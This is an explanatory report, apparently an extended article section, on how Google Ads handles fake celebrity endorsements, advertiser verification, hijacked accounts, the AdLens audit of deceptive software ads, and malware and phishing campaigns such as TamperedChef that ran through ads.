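In December 2026 Courington wrote that Google had suspended "hundreds of thousands" of accounts for impersonating public figures since the 2024 change, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier figure. Taken literally, the phrase means fewer than a million in total, and so fewer than 300,000 after the end of 2024. Perhaps fewer scammers now try this on Google, or the company closes more of their accounts for other reasons. The phrase may also be a loose way of repeating the old number. Courington still advises users to be careful with ads in which a prominent person creates false urgency or promises huge payouts.

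### Recognizing a famous face

At the April 2026 briefing, Sharma said that Google uses ad review, advertiser verification and a system that detects impersonation of public figures to deal with fake endorsements. According to Mir, when asked whether that system could also protect lesser-known people, Sharma replied, "We have an evolving corpus of public figures," and added, "that's a maybe for now."

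The corpus is presumably a collection of reference images or recordings that software can compare with a new ad. Such a system can easily recognize Elon Musk but may not recognize a doctor everyone in one town trusts. Google's policy defines public figures as people who are "famous or well known" and includes online influencers, so the policy may protect many people the software can't yet recognize.

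Google cannot identify a fake endorsement by matching a face alone, because the celebrity may have agreed to appear in the ad. It also needs evidence such as who the advertiser is and what the landing page sells. If a scammer invents a doctor instead of copying a real one, there is nobody to match, although other rules against misrepresentation still apply.

### AI labels are no defense

On 11 November 2026, Google added a note to the policy. An ad that uses AI to impersonate a public figure breaks the rules even if the advertiser has labeled it as AI-made. *Google Ads Disallows Impersonate Public Figures With AI* (Schwartz, 2026) reproduces the note. Google said the note was a clarification and did not change enforcement. The policy already included an example of a violation in which AI-generated videos showed popular YouTubers promoting a get-rich-quick scheme.

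Advertisers could have mistakenly concluded that a properly labeled fake was acceptable, because Google had recently made it easier to label ads. Google's *Updates to AI labeling requirements (July 2026)* (2026) allows text or visual labels inside AI-made images and videos, to help advertisers follow rules in the European Union, India and New York. Google doesn't require a label on every AI-made ad, according to FKKS's *Google adds AI transparency features for ad placements*, but follows local law and has a separate disclosure rule for political ads.

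The clarification makes sense because viewers can learn from a label how an ad was made, but not whether the celebrity agreed to appear in it. A viewer might reasonably assume that a company had paid Musk for permission to use an AI version of his face.

Google treats impersonating a public figure as an egregious violation, so it suspends the advertiser's account without warning as soon as it detects the impersonation. Rijo (2026), in *AI labels won't save public figure impersonators from Google Ads suspension*, points out that the notice mentions neither parody nor advertisers who have a celebrity's permission. Permission is probably enough, because the policy's examples concern false or unauthorized endorsements, and Google tells advertisers to get documented consent before using anyone's name, image or voice to suggest an endorsement. It is less clear whether parody is allowed. The policy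 forbids using an impersonation to scam people, which an obvious joke doesn't do, but Google gives no example of acceptable parody.

Immediate suspension means this uncertainty can harm legitimate advertisers. If a sportswear company pays a runner to appear in its ads and uses AI to translate the runner's speech, Google could mistake the ad for a fake and suspend the account before asking about the contract. The company could appeal with the contract or a public statement from the runner, but its other ads would also be offline in the meantime.

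### What a flower shop and a bank have to prove

Advertiser verification checks the identity of the person behind an ad rather than the person shown in it. Sharma said that verifying a flower shop was "a very different exercise" from verifying an online-only bank. For the shop, Google can check Street View, its collection of street-level photographs, for a florist at the address.

The shop may also need to submit documents. According to Google's *Document requirements for advertiser verification*, Google accepts documents from American businesses such as a certificate of incorporation and a passport or driver's license belonging to someone who manages the account. The name and location must exactly match those in the shop's payments profile. According to *Tasks required for Advertiser verification*, Google may also charge up to $1.95 to the shop's card and ask for a code that appears with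 the charge, to confirm that the advertiser has access to the card's records. People who advertise as individuals may have to confirm a phone number or record a video selfie, which Google compares with their photo ID.

Under Google's *Financial Services Verification*, an advertiser must show that the financial regulator in the relevant country has licensed it or, except in the United Kingdom, that it doesn't need a license. In June 2026 Google announced that it would extend this program to 24 more European countries, for a total of 42, according to PPC Land's *Google expands financial ad verification to 24 EU and EEA countries* (2026). The new requirement took effect on 23 July.

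The program should make fake celebrity investment ads harder to run, because a scammer who openly advertises an investment in one of those countries needs a license. It is less effective against ads that hide what they sell, and it does not stop fake endorsements of diet pills.

Google says the program has helped it block or remove 327.8 million unauthorized financial ads, according to Search Engine Roundtable (2026). The *Ads Safety Report* gives the same number for all ads blocked under the financial services policy in 2025, so the figure probably includes ads that Google would have stopped without checking the advertiser's license.

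Most advertisers face lighter checks than banks do. Most never have to answer Google's questions about their products and their relationships with other organizations. Advertisers can also keep running ads without completing verification if Google hasn't given them a deadline.

### Keeping suspended advertisers out

Verification also makes it harder for suspended advertisers to return under another name. They can get a new email address for free, but a passport, registered company or bank card is harder to replace. If two accounts share one of these, Google has a strong reason to link them.

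Google's *Updates to policy information related to Circumventing systems (November 2025)* (2025) made it explicit that anyone who submits false information during verification will lose their account. According to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Ads Fake Info For Advertiser Verification Programs Disallowed*, one reason Google gives for the rule is that people have used false identities to try to get around enforcement.

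Even when a scammer gets a new identity, verification can make the scam less profitable. Suppose a scammer pays $50 for each new identity and earns $500 from each account before Google closes it, so the scam is still worthwhile. If Google gets better at blocking ads and the scammer earns only $40 per account, each new identity loses money. Verification and fast ad review therefore work better together than alone.

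### How many ads come from verified advertisers

Sharma said that more than 90% of the ads people see on Google come from verified advertisers, and that the company wants to raise that share. In Australia it was 98% in 2025, according to Google. These figures measure the share of ads seen, so the share of advertisers who are verified could be much lower. If 100 large companies placed 90% of the ads people saw and 900 small businesses placed the rest, Google could reach 90% by verifying only the large companies, a tenth of all advertisers.

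Google hasn't published what share of the scam ads people saw came from verified advertisers, which would be a more useful figure. Finishing the rollout could remove much of the problem if almost all of those ads came from the unverified 10%, but it would change little if most came from verified accounts.

Verification shows who an advertiser is but doesn't establish whether its claims are true. A properly registered company can submit genuine documents and still sell a worthless supplement with a fake celebrity endorsement. Google checks the information that advertisers provide but states that it "doesn't guarantee or assume responsibility for" their content or activity.

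Users can click the three dots next to an ad to see a verified advertiser's name and location, and Google also publishes past name changes and policy-related removals and suspensions. This can help if an ad seems to come from a famous bank but the advertiser is an unknown individual in another country. It helps less if the advertiser is an ordinary-sounding marketing company, because many honest businesses have names that customers wouldn't recognize.

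### Stolen accounts

A criminal can avoid verification by taking over an account that has already passed it. The account keeps its owner's verified name and years of normal advertising, and the criminal benefits from its age, which usually counts in an advertiser's favor.

In early 2025 Malwarebytes' *The great Google Ads heist* described fake ads for Google Ads that ran from the hijacked accounts of real people and businesses. Some of these accounts already had hundreds of legitimate ads. The fake ads targeted other advertisers, so criminals could use one stolen account to steal more. The advertiser's name could still reveal that the ads were fake, since it belonged to a business unconnected to Google.

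In AdExchanger's *Google Ad Buyers Are (Still) Being Duped By Sophisticated Account Takeover Scams*, three advertising agency executives said that between August and October 2025, criminals took over accounts they managed. Two said they had lost millions of dollars, and the third put the loss at under $1 million. All three noticed the theft before Google did, and each was still locked out of some clients' accounts after the thieves were gone. One admitted that the agency's own staff had let the thieves in.

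Google told AdExchanger that it secures stolen accounts, restores access and issues credits "as necessary". The executives said any refunds were partial and came only as ad credits. Thieves spent at least some of the money on more Google ads, so Google can earn revenue from a theft it didn't cause.

The thefts remained a threat in 2026. In October, *Fake ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude Ad Portals Capture Credentials and MFA Codes* (The Hacker News, 2026) covered research by the security company Island on websites that posed as advertising tools from well-known AI companies. The sites invited advertisers to connect their accounts, then captured their passwords and one-time login codes. Fadilpašić (2026), in *ChatGPT, Gemini, and Claude imitated in fake ads that steal credentials*, also described criminals targeting advertiser accounts.

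The targets included Google Ads, Meta and TikTok accounts. One fake tool offered a weekly Google Ads briefing, and another supposedly supported manager accounts, which agencies use to run many clients' campaigns from one login. A thief who takes over a manager account may gain access to the accounts of dozens of verified businesses. The criminal operation also used fake refund claims connected with Google Ads.

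Checking the owner's passport more carefully wouldn't prevent the theft of an advertiser's account, because the owner is genuine. Google may ask for verification again after major changes to an account, such as a new billing address, which could expose some thieves. It also considers how the people managing an account behave, so a florist's account that suddenly promotes cryptocurrency with a celebrity's face should look suspicious. Passkeys, which Courington recommends to users, can help prevent the theft. A passkey replaces the password with a key stored on a device or in a password manager. It works only on the real website, so a fake login page can't capture it.

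If the theft succeeds anyway, the policy on fake endorsements can add to the owner's losses. For example, Google could suspend a florist over a fake Musk ad that a thief placed. The suspension would protect users, but the florist would then have to convince Google that someone else was responsible.

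## The AdLens audit of Google's advertisement archive

Google's published figures leave out the violating ads it never caught. In 2026, researchers at New York University and Radboud University in the Netherlands looked for some of these ads using AdLens, a tool they built to search Google's public archive for deceptive software ads. It flagged 3,842 ads that had already run in Europe. The researchers then reported some of them to Google to see how it would respond.

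### The archive and the law behind it

The Ads Transparency Center is a website where anyone can look up the ads an advertiser has run on Google. Google's *5 tips to continue having a safe and positive experience with ads*, published just after the site launched in 2023, describes it as a searchable hub of all ads from verified advertisers. Someone thinking of buying from the camera shop could use it to see what else the shop advertises.

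The archive is most useful for ads shown in the European Union, because Article 39 of the Digital Services Act requires it to include each ad's content, the advertiser, who paid for the ad, the dates it ran and the number of people it reached. Each ad must stay in the archive for a year after it was last shown. Researchers can therefore find an ad and estimate its audience without Google's cooperation.

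The security company Gen Digital relied on the same kind of data to study scam ads on Meta's platforms. It says EU and British transparency rules made its study possible, and argues that scams are no less common in countries without such rules but are harder to measure there.

The archive has gaps, though, because Article 39 requires a service that removes an ad for breaking its rules to replace the ad's content in the archive with the reason for the removal. A search therefore mostly finds ads that Google approved or missed. Limited search functions also prevented a full view of campaigns in which advertisers based in Brazil and Vietnam ran medical ads in the EU, according to a summary published by the US-based Social Science Research Council. The archive works well for looking up a known advertiser, but finding deceptive ads from unknown ones requires collecting and sorting a large number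 of ads, as AdLens does.

### How AdLens sorts the ads

The researchers collected 188,834 ads for software, mobile utilities and computer equipment, all of which had run in at least one country of the European Economic Area (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). Removing ads with exactly the same text cut the sample by about two fifths, to 112,761, according to Antipov (2026), in *Реклама прошла фильтры Google и набрала 100 млн показов*, a detailed Russian account of the study.

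One Polish-language ad that AdLens found told users that someone had attacked their Android phone while they were browsing adult websites, and that the phone had 178 viruses. AdLens first has to turn the picture in an ad like this into text that a language model can process. It does this with optical character recognition, which extracts the words from an image, and machine translation (Tokarz, 2026, *Klikasz na własne ryzyko. Sztuczna inteligencja ujawnia skalę oszustw w Google Ads*).

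A small Google model, EmbeddingGemma, then ranks the ads by how closely they resemble known scam patterns. It makes the comparison using embeddings, lists of numbers that Google's 2024 pipeline also used to find suspicious images. The embedding for "178 viruses" is close to the one for "33 types of viruses", a phrase from another ad in the study, even though the two ads were originally in different languages. The ranking takes little compute and leaves the larger models with far fewer ads to check.

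Two of those larger models, Google's Gemma 3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.5, classify each suspicious ad separately. If their classifications differ, the ad goes to a third model, Gemma 4, whose classification is final. All three are open-weight models, which anyone can download and run on their own computer.

Using a panel reduces mistakes as long as the models don't all make the same ones. Suppose each model wrongly flags 5% of harmless ads and its mistakes have nothing to do with those of the others. The chance that at least two of the three flag the same harmless ad is:

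3 × 0.05² × 0.95 + 0.05³ ≈ 0.7%

The third model would check only the 9.5% of harmless ads on which the first two disagreed. By the same calculation, if each model missed 10% of deceptive ads, the panel would miss 2.8%. The real improvement is probably smaller, because two of the three models come from the same family and all three depend on the same extracted text, so a word misread by the software affects all of them.

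Small error rates matter in a sample this large. If AdLens had wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ads, about 1,100 of the 3,842 ads it flagged would be mistakes. People also checked selected samples, which helps, but the count of deceptive ads still depends partly on the models' judgment.

AdLens can also miss ads that resemble none of the known patterns, because they rank low and never reach the panel. Google's 2024 pipeline had the same weakness. Antipov adds that the tool does worse on ads without text, and that its text recognition doesn't support Cyrillic or Arabic script. This is a gap even within the EU, since Bulgarian is written in Cyrillic. The tool doesn't yet handle video, so the study doesn't cover most of the fake celebrity endorsements discussed above.

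### What the audit cost

The researchers needed a year to build AdLens, but a newspaper or a consumer group could afford to run it. Help Net Security's *Scareware ads keep running on Google’s transparency tool, even after they’re reported* gives the costs from Ritik Roongta, one of the researchers. Running the language models took less than 12 hours on a graphics processor rented at $1.57 an hour, for a total of under $19. A rented server cost another $96.

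At the same rate per ad, the processor time for 8.3 billion ads would cost about $1.4 million, which is very little for a company of Google's size. This isn't a fair estimate of what Google would have to spend, because AdLens doesn't review landing pages, accounts or videos and doesn't have to answer within milliseconds. The figure still suggests that cost isn't what keeps Google from rechecking the text of its older ads.

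### The ads it found

AdLens sorted the ads into three groups.

| Type of ad | Ads flagged | Impressions in Europe | Average per ad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scareware, which frightens people with invented threats | 238 | over 16 million | about 67,000 |
| False claims about what software can do | 3,346 | about 89.9 million | about 27,000 |
| Ads that hide their purpose or advertiser | 258 | at least 1.6 million | |

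The Polish ad about 178 viruses had about 1.1 million impressions, or roughly 7% of the scareware total, according to Spider's Web's *Przepuścił 100 mln fałszywych reklam. Tak Google pomagał oszustom straszyć internautów* (2026). Such ads offer an app that supposedly fixes the problem. An ad can't scan a phone for viruses, so any claim to have found them is dishonest, and a reviewer can reject the ad without opening the landing page.

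False claims can be harder to judge. Some of these ads promised to locate any phone from its number, which an ordinary app plainly cannot do. Others promised to recover photos deleted years ago. Software can sometimes recover deleted photos, so a reviewer may have to decide whether such an ad exaggerates or lies. The most viewed ad in this group had run for more than two years and had 14.5 million impressions, about 16% of the group's total.

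The third group includes a French ad with 1.6 million impressions that gave no information about who had made it or what it was for. Other ads had only a QR code or a button marked "Continue". A user who sees such a button on a download page may think it is part of the page and click it.

Google already had rules against much of this, so the problem in those cases was enforcement. In November 2024 it restricted image ads with standalone buttons that lack a clear explanation, according to Search Engine Roundtable's *Google Updates Misleading Ad Design Policy For Deceptive Buttons In Ads* (2024). Google's *Unwanted software* policy covers programs that make deceptive promises.

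A few advertisers may be responsible for much of the problem. One had placed 90 of the flagged ads, and its ads overall, flagged or not, had been shown more than a billion times. An advertiser of that size has an established account. If the archive still works as Google described it at launch, this advertiser and the others in the study had all passed verification, which would fit the limits of verification described above. However, EU law covers all ads on the largest services, so the European part of the archive may also include unverified advertisers.

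The study found a few thousand ads that together had more than 100 million impressions. The Spider's Web headline wrongly states that Google let through 100 million fake ads, though the article itself explains that an impression isn't a click, an installation or a loss of money. If 1% of the impressions had led to a click (an invented rate), the ads would have brought advertisers about a million visits. Some of those visitors would have closed the page, and others would have paid for a useless app.

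### Reporting the ads to Google

The researchers also tested how Google responds to user complaints by reporting more than 20 of the ads, chosen from ten thematic groups, through the ordinary "Report this ad" button. They used an account based in the EU because Google tells users there the outcome of their reports but gives users in the United States no updates.

Google decided that most of the ads broke no rules. It removed some of the others, but a few that it had acknowledged as violations were still visible a week later. Google also replied that it couldn't review one scareware ad, although the ad was in the public archive at the time and its impression count was still rising.

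An ad can remain in the archive after it stops running, so its presence there alone doesn't prove that users were still seeing it. But Help Net Security reports that some acknowledged violations stayed live, and a slow archive can't explain the rising count in the other case.

The rejected reports are harder to interpret. Google may have been wrong, or AdLens may have flagged ads that were misleading but allowed. The researchers used their own definition of a false claim, which may be stricter than Google's policy. Twenty-odd ads picked to represent different themes are also too few to show how often Google rejects valid reports. The ads that Google recognized as violations but left up are better evidence of a fault, because Google and the researchers agreed that those ads broke the rules.

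The clearest failure involved 42 ads that led to a domain belonging to the TamperedChef malware campaign. The researchers compared landing pages from the ads they audited with lists from protective DNS services, which block connections to sites known to be dangerous. Several services had flagged the domain. Google removed one of the 42 ads after a report, but the others kept running.

Published accounts differ on how many of the 42 ads the researchers reported. Tokarz writes that they reported all of them, which would mean Google didn't act on 41 warnings about ads that led to malware. According to Help Net Security, they reported only one. In that case, Google handled the report correctly but didn't look for other ads with the same destination. The second account is more likely because Help Net Security interviewed Roongta, and Antipov's account agrees with it.

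Even in that version, the remaining ads should have been easy to find. Google records the address of every landing page, so a search for the domain would have found all 42 at once, without a text model or a subtle judgment about what the ads promised.

Roongta said the team had tried "extensively" to reach Google's trust and safety staff about a better way to report malicious addresses, so that Google could block them all together, but got no response. Tokarz reports that Google's public position is that a report doesn't automatically block the whole campaign. This policy protects honest advertisers from false reports, but it doesn't explain why Google leaves the rest of a campaign running after its own staff or software has confirmed the violation and the domain is on several lists of dangerous sites.

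Blocking domains isn't a complete solution either. Roongta pointed out that the operators often change their domains and register them through many companies, so Google would have to keep updating its list. Some domains are also shared, and blocking an entire website builder because one customer used it to spread malware would block thousands of honest shops.

Other researchers have found the same problem with accounts. Malwarebytes' *Repeat offenders drive bulk of tech support scams via Google Ads* describes one advertiser account linked to over 30 incidents in about three months. Malwarebytes had been reporting fraudulent ads to Google for a year and kept finding the same accounts behind them.

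European law gives people who report ads some ways to object. According to *The EU Digital Services Act* (2025), a legal overview of the rules for online advertising, people who disagree with a decision on an ad by an online platform such as YouTube can use an internal complaint system or out-of-court settlement. Platforms should also suspend customers who frequently supply manifestly illegal ads, and they must handle reports from "trusted flaggers" without undue delay. Trusted flaggers are organizations that a national regulator has approved for their expertise.

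These rights are of limited use to someone who has just seen a fake virus warning, because few people will dispute an ad they can close. A trusted flagger that specializes in malware could do more, since it could report a list of related ads and expect a prompt answer.

### The iPhone storage ad

Chris Greening, the developer behind the website atomic14, went through the same process as a user. He was running out of storage when he accidentally clicked on the ad mentioned earlier that imitated an iPhone storage warning. Google rejected both of his reports and gave the same answer to other people who reported the ad.

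The YouTube ad Greening encountered closely resembles the scareware in the AdLens sample, which included an ad that began "Storage Almost Full". Greening's experience therefore isn't a complete oddity, though the YouTube ad may not have been in the sample.

Gemini's assessment of the ad, which Greening published in September 2026, gave detailed reasons for rejecting it. The picture imitated an Apple system message, its "Yes" and "No" buttons were only part of the image, and a warning that some features might stop working pressured the user. Greening asked why Google wasn't using its own model.

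Google uses Gemini to review ads, so the problem may not be the model's ability to recognize this one. The review system may give Gemini different instructions, use a smaller version of the model, or require more certainty before blocking an ad. The reports may also have gone to a person or another system. Greening suspected overworked human reviewers, but Google didn't say in its replies who or what had made the decision.

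The answer also doesn't show how Gemini would perform on other ads. A program that rejected every ad would have passed Greening's test. Testing whether the model can tell good ads from bad ones would also require showing it honest ads, especially ones that resemble bad ads, such as an ad for a real storage app with a picture of a full phone.

Suppose a model catches 95% of bad ads and rejects only 2% of honest ones. Among a million new ads, of which 1% are bad, it would reject 9,500 bad ads and 19,800 honest ones. About two thirds of the rejected ads would be honest, even though the model would do very well in a test on a few obvious scams.

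Greening's case is better evidence about how Google handles reports. An ad that several users have complained about is much more likely to be deceptive than one with no complaints. It is then practical for Google to run a slower check with a large model, and to have a person review the ad if the model's result differs from the first decision. Such a check would probably have worked for this ad.

### What 3.4% does and doesn't mean

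The 3,842 flagged ads are about 3.4% of the 112,761 different ads in the AdLens sample. This share is not the rate of deceptive ads across Google, because fake virus warnings naturally suit ads for software and phone utilities, and the rate for flower shops or airlines is presumably lower. Errors by the tool could have made the share too high or too low. Removing duplicates also affected it, because a text that ran in 50 ads counted only once. If scammers copy their ads more often than honest companies do, the share was higher before duplicates were removed.

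Antipov contrasts the study with Google's claim to have stopped over 99% of violating ads before they were shown, and correctly argues that even the small remainder can add up to millions of impressions. But AdLens mostly found ads that Google hadn't caught. These belong to U, the missing number in the formula given earlier, so the study can't refute the 99% figure.

The audit can't refute the broader claim about all violating ads either, because its sample is too small and specialized. Lowering the share stopped before serving to 98% would take 83 million uncaught ads, as the earlier table shows. At the 3.4% rate for software, about 2.4 billion different ads would have had to run to include that many. Google doesn't publish how many ran in 2025, and there is no good reason to apply the software rate to all of them. Google may also count copies that AdLens merged, which makes the figures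 even harder to combine.

The periods also differ, since Google's figure covers 2025, while some ads in the study had been running for years. The ad with 14.5 million impressions must have passed its first review by the summer of 2024, before Google introduced instant review of text ads. Better checks at submission won't stop an ad like this unless Google also rechecks ads it has already approved.

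Repeating the audit with ads that first ran in 2026 would provide more information about Gemini than the first audit did. Using the same method, the researchers could compare the scam rate in the new sample with the rate among older ads. They would need to adjust for how long each ad had been online, since newer ads have had less time to be reported and removed. They would also have to add new scam patterns to the ranking step. Otherwise, the measured rate could fall simply because scammers had changed their wording.

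Roongta said the tool could easily be adapted to the ad archives of Meta and Amazon and to subjects such as healthcare and gambling. Results from several companies would help show whether Google's problem is unusual, if the archives cover the same kinds of ads and count impressions similarly.

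## Scam and malware campaigns that ran through Google ads

The AdLens researchers linked 42 ads to TamperedChef, a campaign that used free PDF software to steal passwords. Security companies have traced the campaign from its ads to its victims. Two other campaigns, a wave of fake security warnings and a phishing ad for a Google product, became public in September and October 2026.

### Fake lock screens

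The fake warnings reached people through ads on legitimate websites. TechSpot's *Fake "locked computer" alerts in Google Ads are tricking users* (2026) lists maps, weather, real estate, sports and document-hosting pages among those that showed the ads. Google had placed the ads in space it rented from these sites, which had not been hacked.

Clicking the ad opened what looked like an ordinary online shop called ShopEase. A fake warning then filled the screen. On Windows it imitated Microsoft Defender, the built-in security software, and on a Mac it imitated alerts from Apple. The page hid the cursor and the address bar, interfered with keyboard shortcuts and played alarming sounds. It made the computer seem infected and locked, though it was neither, so that the user would call the phone number on the screen. The scammers who answered asked for payment, personal details or remote access to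 the computer.

*A Fake Security Locker, Delivered by Google Ads* (Marquez, 2026), written for the security company Netskope, describes the campaign. Netskope's software had flagged a group of suspicious web addresses. Between 31 August and 14 September, Netskope saw users at 619 of its customer organizations click on the ads. It found the ads on at least 284 sites and counted more than 250 Google campaign IDs, which identify sets of ads an advertiser runs together.

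Netskope's software blocked the pages at these 619 organizations, so they should not be counted as victims. The campaign's true reach was probably much larger, because Netskope sees only its own customers' traffic. That leaves out most people at home, who have no IT department to ask whether a warning is real. About 62% of the organizations were in the United States, 16% in Japan and 14% in Australia, according to Novaknown's *Scammers Used Google Ads on at Least 284 Sites* (2026). Those shares depend partly on where Netskope has customers.

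Netskope sells protection against this kind of attack, so it benefits from publicity about it. The press coverage repeats Netskope's counts, and nobody else seems to have checked them. There is independent evidence that such ads exist, though. In August 2026 a website owner described ads from AdSense, Google's service for publishers, that led visitors to fake Apple and Microsoft warnings, and removed AdSense from the site. Malwarebytes' *Dozens of Google products targeted by scammers via malicious search ads* described Google ads that led to similar lock screens for Windows and Mac in 2024.

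Google did not dispute Netskope's findings. It said it had "zero tolerance for scams", was investigating the campaigns and would act against accounts that broke its rules. According to TechSpot, Google did not explain why its systems had missed the ads or say whether it had removed all of them.

Scammers also use other ad networks. Netskope's *Malicious Bing Ads Lead to Widespread Azure Tech Support Scams* (2026) describes a spike in tech support scams in February at 48 American organizations, where users had searched Microsoft's Bing for simple words such as "amazon" and clicked on a malicious ad.

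Google may do better than some competitors. Novaknown cites a report by GeoEdge, a company that checks ads for publishers, which found that 0.32% of impressions on Google's ad supply, or about one in 300, were malicious in the second quarter of 2025. The figures for two other platforms were 0.61% and 1.09%. GeoEdge has a product to sell, and its sample may not be typical of Google's ads as a whole, but its figure measures what users were shown, which Google's own report doesn't do. Tech-support scams made up 18% of malicious ad activity across all the platforms in GeoEdge's report. If that share also held for Google, about one impression in 1,700 came from such a scam.

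### Google's ban on tech-support ads

Google had been trying to keep tech-support scams out of its ads for eight years. On 31 August 2018, *Restricting ads in third-party tech support services* (Graff, 2018) announced worldwide restrictions on ads from companies that offer support for other companies' products. Graff, then a policy director at Google, explained that the fraud took place away from Google's platform, which made it increasingly hard to tell bad providers from legitimate ones. An ad for a fake computer repair service can look exactly like an ad for a real one, and customers can only discover the difference during the phone call.

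Google planned to let legitimate providers advertise after verification. It tested a verification program for a year, then decided in September 2019 that the risk of abuse was still too high and kept the ban.

Google's current *Third-party consumer technical support* policy prohibits ads for virus removal, data recovery, software installation, hardware repair and websites that compare support services. Companies that serve only businesses may still advertise. Google gives at least seven days' warning before it suspends an account under this policy, but the lock-screen advertisers also broke the rule against cloaking, for which Google suspends accounts immediately.

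The ban on tech support ads only blocks advertisers who openly offer support. It keeps scammers from advertising fake support to people searching for help, who would be much easier to fool than someone checking the weather. But it also blocks honest neighborhood computer repair shops, and it can't stop a scam that doesn't mention tech support until after the click. The scammers in Netskope's report got through by appearing to run an online shop.

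### A false login page for Google Cloud

David Vallejo, who makes debugging tools for users of Google's analytics products, was phished in October 2026 while trying to reach Google Cloud Console, the website where customers manage the servers and data they keep with Google. He searched Google for "cloud console" and clicked an ad near the top of the results. The ad led to a copy of the console's home page, built with Google Sites, a free tool that lets anyone publish a page at a Google address.

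The login button on that page led to a different domain with a name resembling Google's. According to *Analytics engineer phished through Google ad for Google Cloud Console* (Rijo, 2026), the attackers' server there passed everything Vallejo typed to Google and passed Google's replies back. The deception is hard to spot because the pages the victim sees, including any request for a one-time code, come from the real login system. As the data passes through their server, the attackers can copy the password, the code, and the session cookie (the small file that keeps a user logged in).

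Vallejo noticed almost immediately, changed the password and reported no loss. Vallejo then repeated the test in a newly installed browser to rule out a malicious extension as the cause of the redirect, and got the same result.

This is one person's account, and nobody has published how many others saw the ad or entered their passwords. It is also unclear what Google did about the ad or its advertiser. But the account is plausible, because in early 2025 Malwarebytes had found fake ads for Google Ads that also led to pages on Google Sites.

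A passkey would have protected Vallejo, since it doesn't work on a lookalike domain. Courington also recommends checking who the advertiser is, which could have helped if the ad was in the name of an unfamiliar company. Vallejo didn't publish the advertiser's name.

### TamperedChef

TamperedChef reached people who wanted a free PDF editor and installed AppSuite PDF Editor from a website. For weeks the program appeared mostly harmless, although it regularly checked the attackers' servers for updates. On 21 August 2025 those servers sent instructions that turned it into an infostealer, which collects passwords and cookies saved in the browser.

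*Tamperedchef*, an analysis by the Swedish security company Truesec, dates the start of the campaign to 26 June 2025, when many of its websites were registered or first promoted the editor. Someone had already submitted a copy of the program to VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service, on 15 May. Truesec traced the same group back to at least August 2024, when it was promoting other free tools, including web browsers.

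Truesec found codes from at least five Google ad campaigns in the traffic to the download sites, which is good evidence that the group bought Google ads. It also noted that the 56 days between the launch and the theft were close to the usual length of a Google campaign, and suggested that the attackers had let their ads finish before the theft. This is weak evidence, because advertisers can choose how long to run their ads. Still, waiting helped the attackers because they could collect more installations before anyone had a reason to raise the alarm.

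Other researchers confirmed much of this. The Hacker News' *TamperedChef Malware* (2025) reports that the security company Expel separately found a large ad campaign for AppSuite and similar PDF tools, some of which installed other harmful programs without permission. Shetty's *TamperedChef serves bad ads, with infostealers as the main course* describes an investigation in which the security company Sophos found more than 300 affected machines at over 100 customers in 19 countries. Sophos discovered them on 3 September, almost two weeks after the theft began.

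Google ads weren't the only route to these machines. In the one case Shetty traces in detail, the user searched Bing for an appliance manual and followed a sponsored result to ManualsLib, a legitimate manual library, where an ad led to the PDF editor. The attackers also manipulated ordinary search rankings, and Shetty lists forum links and phishing emails as other possible routes. Nobody has published how many of the 300 machines were infected through Google ads.

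Truesec writes that Google was apparently "very helpful" when alerted to the campaign, but doesn't say what Google did. Of the three campaigns, only this one is known to have run during 2025, the year covered by Google's 99% figure. That figure includes the campaign's ads only if Google caught them.

### Why review before serving misses campaigns

A review before an ad runs can only judge what exists at the time. In the TamperedChef case, even an expert who installed the PDF editor in July 2025 would have seen a program that edited PDFs. Its heavily disguised code might have raised suspicion, but the program wasn't yet stealing anything. A faster or more intelligent first review would have done little about a change that came eight weeks later.

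Repeated checks can help catch landing pages that turn harmful after the first review. If a page changes at a random moment and every check works perfectly, Google will find the change after an average of three and a half days with weekly checks, or 30 minutes with hourly checks. Hourly checks require 168 times as many visits, so it makes sense to check unfamiliar advertisers more often than established ones.

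Frequent checks don't help against cloaking. The lock-screen pages that Netskope reported showed automated scanners only a shop, so a scanner could have returned every hour and found nothing wrong.

Trusted hosts cause a different problem because anyone can publish a page on some of them, while the reputation belongs to the company that runs the service. Reputation is normally a useful clue, since a site that has existed for 20 years is less likely to be a scam than one that appeared yesterday. The lock screens were also on cloud services that many honest businesses use, so Google couldn't simply refuse every ad that led to those services.

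A large operation can survive the loss of most of its ads. Novaknown reports 457 web hosts behind the lock screens, so closing one would barely have affected the rest. Netskope saw 250 campaign IDs. If Google had stopped 99% of this operation's campaigns before they ran, those 250 would have been the remaining 1% of about 25,000. Scammers could perhaps submit that many with automated tools, but it seems more likely that Google stopped a much smaller share of these well-disguised ads than of bad ads in general. Netskope's figures don't show how many accounts were involved, since one account can run many campaigns.

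### Signals that could have caught them

Google says its models consider the advertiser's account and website as well as the ad, and each campaign left evidence in these places. The lock-screen pages were the most repetitive. According to Marquez, all the flagged addresses showed the same shop. Google's 2024 pipeline applied a decision about one image to near duplicates, and doing the same for landing pages could have linked hundreds of addresses after a single confirmed case. A shared design isn't enough by itself, because thousands of honest shops use the same templates, but it would have been much stronger evidence when combined with new accounts, similar campaign patterns and complaints from publishers.

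The Cloud Console ad should have been easier to catch. Google knows which advertiser accounts are its own, so it could look more closely at any other advertiser whose ad seems to offer a Google login. Some would be legitimate, such as companies that teach Google Cloud, but they don't need visitors' Google passwords. The domain behind the login button was also only about two months old, and Google says its models can use a domain's age to judge a website's reputation. A reviewer would have had to look beyond the first page to find that domain.

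Before 21 August 2025, the best clue to TamperedChef was probably its operators' history. They had already promoted other tools that security companies considered unwanted, and they were advertising similar PDF programs on dozens of new websites. Connecting these to one group would have been difficult because the software carried digital signatures in the names of at least four companies.

After that date, Google no longer had to rely on such clues. By the end of August, Truesec had published a list of about 50 web addresses that distributed the software. The list includes the domain that Antipov says the 42 ads in the AdLens audit led to. Google could have used the list to block any of those ads submitted after it came out.
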